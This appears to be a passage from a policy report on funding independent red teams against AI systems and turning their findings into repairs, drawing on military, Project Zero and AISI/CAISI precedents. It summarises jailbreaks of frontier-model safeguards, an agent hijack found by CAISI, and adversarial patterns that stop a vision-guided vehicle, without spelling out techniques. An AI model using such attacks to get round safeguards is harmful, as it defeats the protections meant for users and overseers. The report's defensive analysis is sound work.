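Independent attackers can't correct every error, because a defence may also look good for reasons unrelated to the strength of the attack. *0%, 45%, or 99%* gives an example in which the attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same. The defence had a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on what text it could read during scoring.

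*When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) describes a keyword-based scoring rule that also counted an empty answer as safe. Under such a rule, a defence can improve its score by changing the wording of a model's answers, or by stopping the model from answering, even if that makes the model useless.

Language models often judge the answers in these tests. Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that a defence may filter answers in much the same way as the judge. The defence could then score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

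A funder therefore needs someone other than the defence's inventor to check the scoring as well as carry out the attacks, as NIST's test team did for TrojAI. The score should also count any loss of ordinary performance, as TrojAI's fidelity score did.

### What independent attackers need

Like Vassilev and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues want attackers to know the details of any defence they test. An enemy that captured a vehicle could learn how its defence works.

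Apruzzese and colleagues make a good case for also testing defences against less informed attackers. Full knowledge of a real system can be expensive to get, and a cheap defence that stops most of the likely attackers may be worth having. SABER plans to vary what its red team knows, which could produce evidence about both informed and less informed attackers. If only the informed attackers succeed, the operator needs to know both results.

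Lack of access often makes defences hard to test. Rando and colleagues complain that many leading language models are closed to outsiders and change without notice, so testers can't tell whether an attack failed because the defence improved or because the model changed. About 80 per cent of the backdoor papers came with source code, which made it much easier for Abad and colleagues to test the defences. A funder could require its grant holders to release their code, or give testers private access to a fixed version if the code is secret.

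None of this requires a separate attack programme. Nasr and colleagues came from several companies and universities, and their tests were valuable because they tried hard to break other people's work. They also advise inventors to attack their own defences, because designers often know best where their defences are weak. A joint programme can fund both kinds of testing, provided that the outside attackers don't depend on the inventors for money or credit. ARIA's rule that no organisation may hold both roles is one way to arrange this.

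Attack researchers also need good defences to test against. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) points out that a new attack may succeed because it is strong or because the researcher set up the defence badly. The contest it describes took separate entries for attack and defence and ran every attack against every defence, so both sides faced opponents they hadn't chosen. The contest did not test attacks tailored to a particular defence, because each attack produced one set of altered images for use against all the defences.

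An attack-only programme like SABER can provide independent attackers, but it can't make sure they have a serious defence to attack.

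## How can a separate attack team's findings be made to lead to repairs?

The US military has run separate attack teams for decades, and some of them changed the systems they studied. One of the oldest is the Navy's programme to find ways of detecting its own missile submarines, which carry nuclear weapons and depend on staying hidden.

### The Navy looks for its own submarines

In an October 1968 memo, John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, proposed separating this work from the Navy's research on hunting enemy submarines by giving it its own budget line and partly different staff. The technologies were similar, but he feared that people who worked on both problems might "gravitate to one position to the detriment of the other". He also expected the two groups to compete. Ravnus, who helped to set up the programme, reproduces the memo in *The Submarine Review*.

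Work began in fiscal year 1970. The Navy chose the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the main contractor partly because it had done no research on hunting submarines and would take a fresh look. By 1971, according to Holmboe (1992), the defence secretary's office and the Navy's top officer were closely watching the laboratory team's work.

The researchers wanted to know what the laws of physics would allow an enemy to detect, whether or not the Soviet Union could detect it yet. They studied many possible signs, including radar reflections from antennas, the submarine's wake and the glow of sea life disturbed by the submarine. They considered a promising method fully investigated only after a full-scale trial at sea, so some projects took ten years or more.

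Most of the results are secret, but Ravnus lists some that led to changes. Crews began to use a floating wire antenna differently after the programme measured how easily radar could detect it. Researchers developed countermeasures for a communications buoy that was visible from above. A sister project worked out tactics for avoiding and escaping pursuers, and tested them in exercises.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by a committee that advises the Pentagon, attributes the programme's long life partly to stable funding and access to details of the submarines. The programme also answered directly to a senior official who was outside the submarines' own management and could order corrective action. According to Ravnus, however, the programme belonged until 1983 to the Strategic Systems Project Office, which knew the missile submarines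 intimately, and only then moved to the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations. It kept its own budget line, for which the US Navy requested about $36 million for fiscal year 2018 (*SSBN Security Tech Program*, 2017).

The programme is a good precedent for using independent attackers, but not for leaving out defence. Its objectives included countermeasures from the beginning, and in 1986 the Navy added a separate programme to build prototypes of them. Foster wanted the people who protected American submarines to be separate from the people who hunted foreign ones, but he wanted finding weaknesses to remain connected to dealing with them.

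### Red teams with and without contact

In 2003 the Defense Science Board described the Air Force Red Team as independent of the offices that ran individual projects. The team belonged to the Air Force's Directorate of Electronics and Special Programs, covered the whole service, and had the money and authority to run its own field tests. It also worked with the blue side and recommended improvements. The team counted it a success when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. In one case the Air Force limited initial production and later got a better product through an upgrade.

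Research on aircraft survivability also shows how attack work can outlast DARPA's involvement. Upton and Thurman describe a programme at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on detecting low-flying aircraft that are hard to see on radar. DARPA sponsored it, then transferred it to the Air Force between 1982 and 1986, and it became a continuing evaluation of how well aircraft survive. SABER's red team will similarly need another organisation to take it over if anyone is to retest repairs after January 2028.

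For almost two decades, missile-defence managers used red teams to work out how an enemy might get missiles past the defences. Some of these teams had little contact with the system's designers, and the Defense Science Board found that their work tended to have little effect on the programme. In one long-running project, small groups of young officers and engineers built countermeasures with standard tools and commercial electronics. Several of the countermeasures worked in flight tests, but the Board couldn't tell whether they had led to much change in the programme.

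Other missile-defence teams were supposed to exchange details with the designers continuously, but the Board had the impression that this had been difficult to sustain. The director was appointing a "white team" to bring the two sides together. SABER is more like the teams that had little contact, since its two sides don't exchange information during experiments.

The Board relied on briefings and its members' experience, and it did not count repairs. But the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's own auditor, later found similar problems. It reported that the department's cyber red teams did not report vulnerabilities effectively, and that the organisations they had tested did not fix or mitigate all of them. So a red team's findings may go unfixed even when it works for the same department as its target.

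### A deadline with a consequence

A red team outside the government usually can't order anyone to repair anything. Google's Project Zero instead sets a deadline and publishes the flaw when the deadline passes. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers had practised coordinated disclosure, in which the software's maker decides when the public learns of a flaw. Many fixes in that period took over six months and some never came, according to the team's rules (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025).

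The rules are now as follows:

- The maker has 90 days to release a fix, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
- If the maker commits to a fix within 14 days after the 90-day deadline, the team may wait for it.
- If the fix arrives in time, the team normally publishes the details 30 days later, so that users can install it first. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline.
- If the maker refuses to fix the flaw, the team publishes the details with its assessment of the refusal.

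Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed about 85 per cent of the flaws within 90 days. Google reports a figure of 96.9 per cent when fixes made during the two-week grace period are included. The team also helps to develop patches, some of which were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

Recent repairs have been fairly quick. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 reports from 2026 that had been closed by 3 November. The median time to a fix was 42 days, and three took longer than 90. Another six flaws were past the deadline and unfixed, so the median somewhat understates how long repairs take. Five of those six were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, and the two oldest had gone unfixed for more than seven months. A public deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a repair, even when the attackers and the builders work for the same company.

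As Heartbleed showed, users may wait a long time for a fix when one company has to build another's patch into its own product. Willis (2025) announced a trial meant to shorten that wait. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now announces that it has done so, without giving technical details, so that companies that will need to build in the patch know to expect it. Its list of reports has a column for the first date on which a user's device was known to be protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

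### Disclosure when there is no patch

A patch deadline makes less sense for a weakness like prompt injection, because a developer might make such attacks harder within 90 days without repairing the weakness. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reports that OpenAI, like the NCSC, doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection fully.

Publishing the details could then do more harm than with ordinary software. Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because each report usually covers only one part of an attack and the patch tends to follow soon after. Neither reason applies to the printed sheets that stop the ground vehicle, because anyone with the design could print them, and the army might need months to retrain and test the vision model.

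It is also harder to say when an AI flaw is fixed. Suppose the sheets stopped the vehicle in 90 per cent of trials before retraining and 5 per cent afterwards, but a slightly different pattern still stops it in 60 per cent. The builders could truthfully mark the reported flaw as fixed, though the vehicle would be little safer against an enemy who tries other patterns. A report on an AI flaw therefore needs to give the success rates of both the original attack and related ones, before and after the repair.

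A funder could keep the 90-day deadline but let the developer meet it by repairing the weakness, restricting the system's use or warning operators. The public notice could leave out the design of the sheets. This is weaker than Project Zero's threat, but developers wouldn't have to make a repair that isn't possible.

Some AI developers can at least deliver repairs faster than most software makers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, whereas the builders of the ground vehicle have to update each vehicle.

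### What government testers achieved with AI developers

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), attack AI companies' systems with the companies' consent. AISI says it does this to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their security. Neither institute builds the repairs, so both are useful precedents for a separate attack team.

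In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI received early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities, which they first thought an attacker couldn't use. After further work, they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let someone control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If the testers had reported only their first assessment, OpenAI might have given the vulnerabilities low priority.

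AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May to August 2025, AISI tested safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some restrictions removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again.

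AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's code or in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and others to more training for the filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, it took sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any forbidden request. The attempts also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker.

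Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar access to the filters that protect its Claude models, including the filters' scores and design documents. During critical periods the teams communicated daily. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company patched some of the weaknesses they found. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A rule that counted only patches for individual flaws would have undervalued that redesign.

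These are the companies' own accounts, and both had reason to describe the cooperation favourably. NIST confirms that the companies made security improvements because of CAISI's work, but refers readers to them for details. The repairs also had limits, since AISI found in December 2025 that it could still bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

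A 2026 test of GPT-5.5 shows that the last step, checking whether a repair works, can fail even when the testers have access, skill and a cooperative developer. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in six hours, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI couldn't verify the final version because the one it received was configured wrongly.

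Developers can do some retesting themselves. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. This suggests that old findings can improve a new model, but outsiders using new attacks might get a different figure.

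CAISI made further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with fewer safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The scheme is voluntary, but companies that sell a model have commercial reasons to fix it, which a research project with an expiring budget may lack.

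### Terms for an attack-only programme

These cases suggest five terms that a funder could write into a programme like SABER. The attackers' contracts can cover only some of them, because the vehicle's builders are not party to those contracts. The funder would need a separate agreement with the vehicle's owner before the first experiment, while the funder can still choose a different vehicle.

Attackers should record each finding in enough detail for the builders to reproduce it, including the number of trials and the software version. Keeping these records takes time that the attackers could otherwise spend on new attacks. The builders could also dismiss an embarrassing finding by saying that they can't reproduce it, so an observer from neither side could attend the attempt to reproduce it and settle disputes. The funder could hold back part of the payment until the builders have repaired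 the vehicle so that it stops again.

The second term sets a deadline for giving the builders a version of the findings they are allowed to read. SABER's later experiments on the ground vehicle are about three months apart, so a 30-day deadline would leave about 60 days for repairs before the red team returns. That is longer than Project Zero's recent median repair time, though a vision model may well take longer to repair than a phone's software. The funder would have to pay someone to write the releasable version and reserve an official's time to approve it. Officials in a hurry may remove so much that the builders can't use what is left. The attackers could draft the version during the experiment, while a cleared engineer from the blue team checks that it is still useful.

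The agency has to budget for repairs before anyone knows what needs repair. Setting aside a fifth of the value of SABER's known contracts would take about $2.5 million, more than half the value of Lockheed Martin's contract, so the programme would probably lose some attack research. The agency could put the money in the vehicle project's budget, which would keep SABER attack-only. But the amount will be a guess, and the builders may spend it on easy faults or on work they had planned anyway. They may also build less carefully if someone else pays for repairs. Releasing the money separately for each finding would reduce these problems but add paperwork.

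Someone other than the builders should then test the repair. The original attackers know the weakness best, but their reputation may benefit if the repair fails, so at least one outsider should take part. The testers should use the version that soldiers will receive, try variations as well as the original sheets, and check that the vehicle still drives normally. Another week in the field is expensive, and the managers of a late programme will be tempted to cancel it. The contract could reserve the last experiment for repaired systems, though this would leave less time for finding new weaknesses.

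Finally, a named official should have to answer every finding in writing by a set date. The official could order a repair, restrict the vehicle's use or accept the risk, and would have to give a reason. They need authority over the vehicle's budget or use, like the senior official in the Navy's programme who could order changes. The duty takes up a senior person's time and exposes them to blame if they accept a risk that later leads to deaths. They may accept every risk with the same vague sentence, or move to another job before the answers are due. The duty should therefore belong to the post, and a list of overdue answers and accepted risks should go to the Pentagon's test office and the relevant committees of Congress. For secret findings, that list would have to replace publicity.

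### Counting findings or counting repairs

A funder also has to decide what to count. Suppose team A reports 20 weaknesses in the vehicle and the builders repair 4, while team B reports 12 and the builders repair 9. Team A does better if the funder counts findings, and team B does better if it counts repairs. The next table adds an invented detail that makes it less clear that team B did more for the vehicle's safety.

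| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| In ordinary code | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| In the vision model | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Repaired | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Share repaired | 20% | 75% | 41% |

The builders repaired every flaw in the ordinary code and none in the vision model. Team B's findings therefore led to more repairs only because it looked where repairs were easy. Team A may have found the weaknesses that would do the most damage in battle, and its reports may have been as good as Team B's.

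If the funder pays team A according to how many repairs its findings lead to, the team can look for small bugs in the route planner instead of testing the vision model. It can also report one flaw as three, or ask the builders beforehand what they could easily fix. The team could do all this without being dishonest, because the contract rewards it. The funder would get more repairs but learn less about the weaknesses that led it to start the programme.

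A red team does not control most of what happens to its findings. Officials may release a report late, or the builders may run out of money. The red team should therefore be paid for things it can influence, such as the severity of a weakness and whether others can reproduce it. An outside panel could grade severity before anyone knows how hard the repair will be.

Repairs are a fairer measure of the whole programme, because its managers can arrange money, permission and access for both sides. Across both teams, 13 of the 32 findings led to repairs, assuming no duplicates. The managers should also report what happened to the other 19. If the army has restricted the vehicle's use because of 12 of them and nobody has answered the remaining seven, those seven are the managers' most obvious failure.

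A better measure would be how much the repairs help under a new attack. Suppose the vehicle averages 30 kilometres an hour normally and 12 under attack. After the repairs, an equally capable team using new attacks slows it to 21. The repairs have recovered nine of the 18 kilometres an hour lost to the first attack, or half. This is the same calculation as GARD's score for a defence, applied to a vehicle in the field. This measure requires another expensive experiment, and the vehicle may do better only because the new team is less skilled or less lucky than the first, so the managers should still publish how many severe findings remain open.
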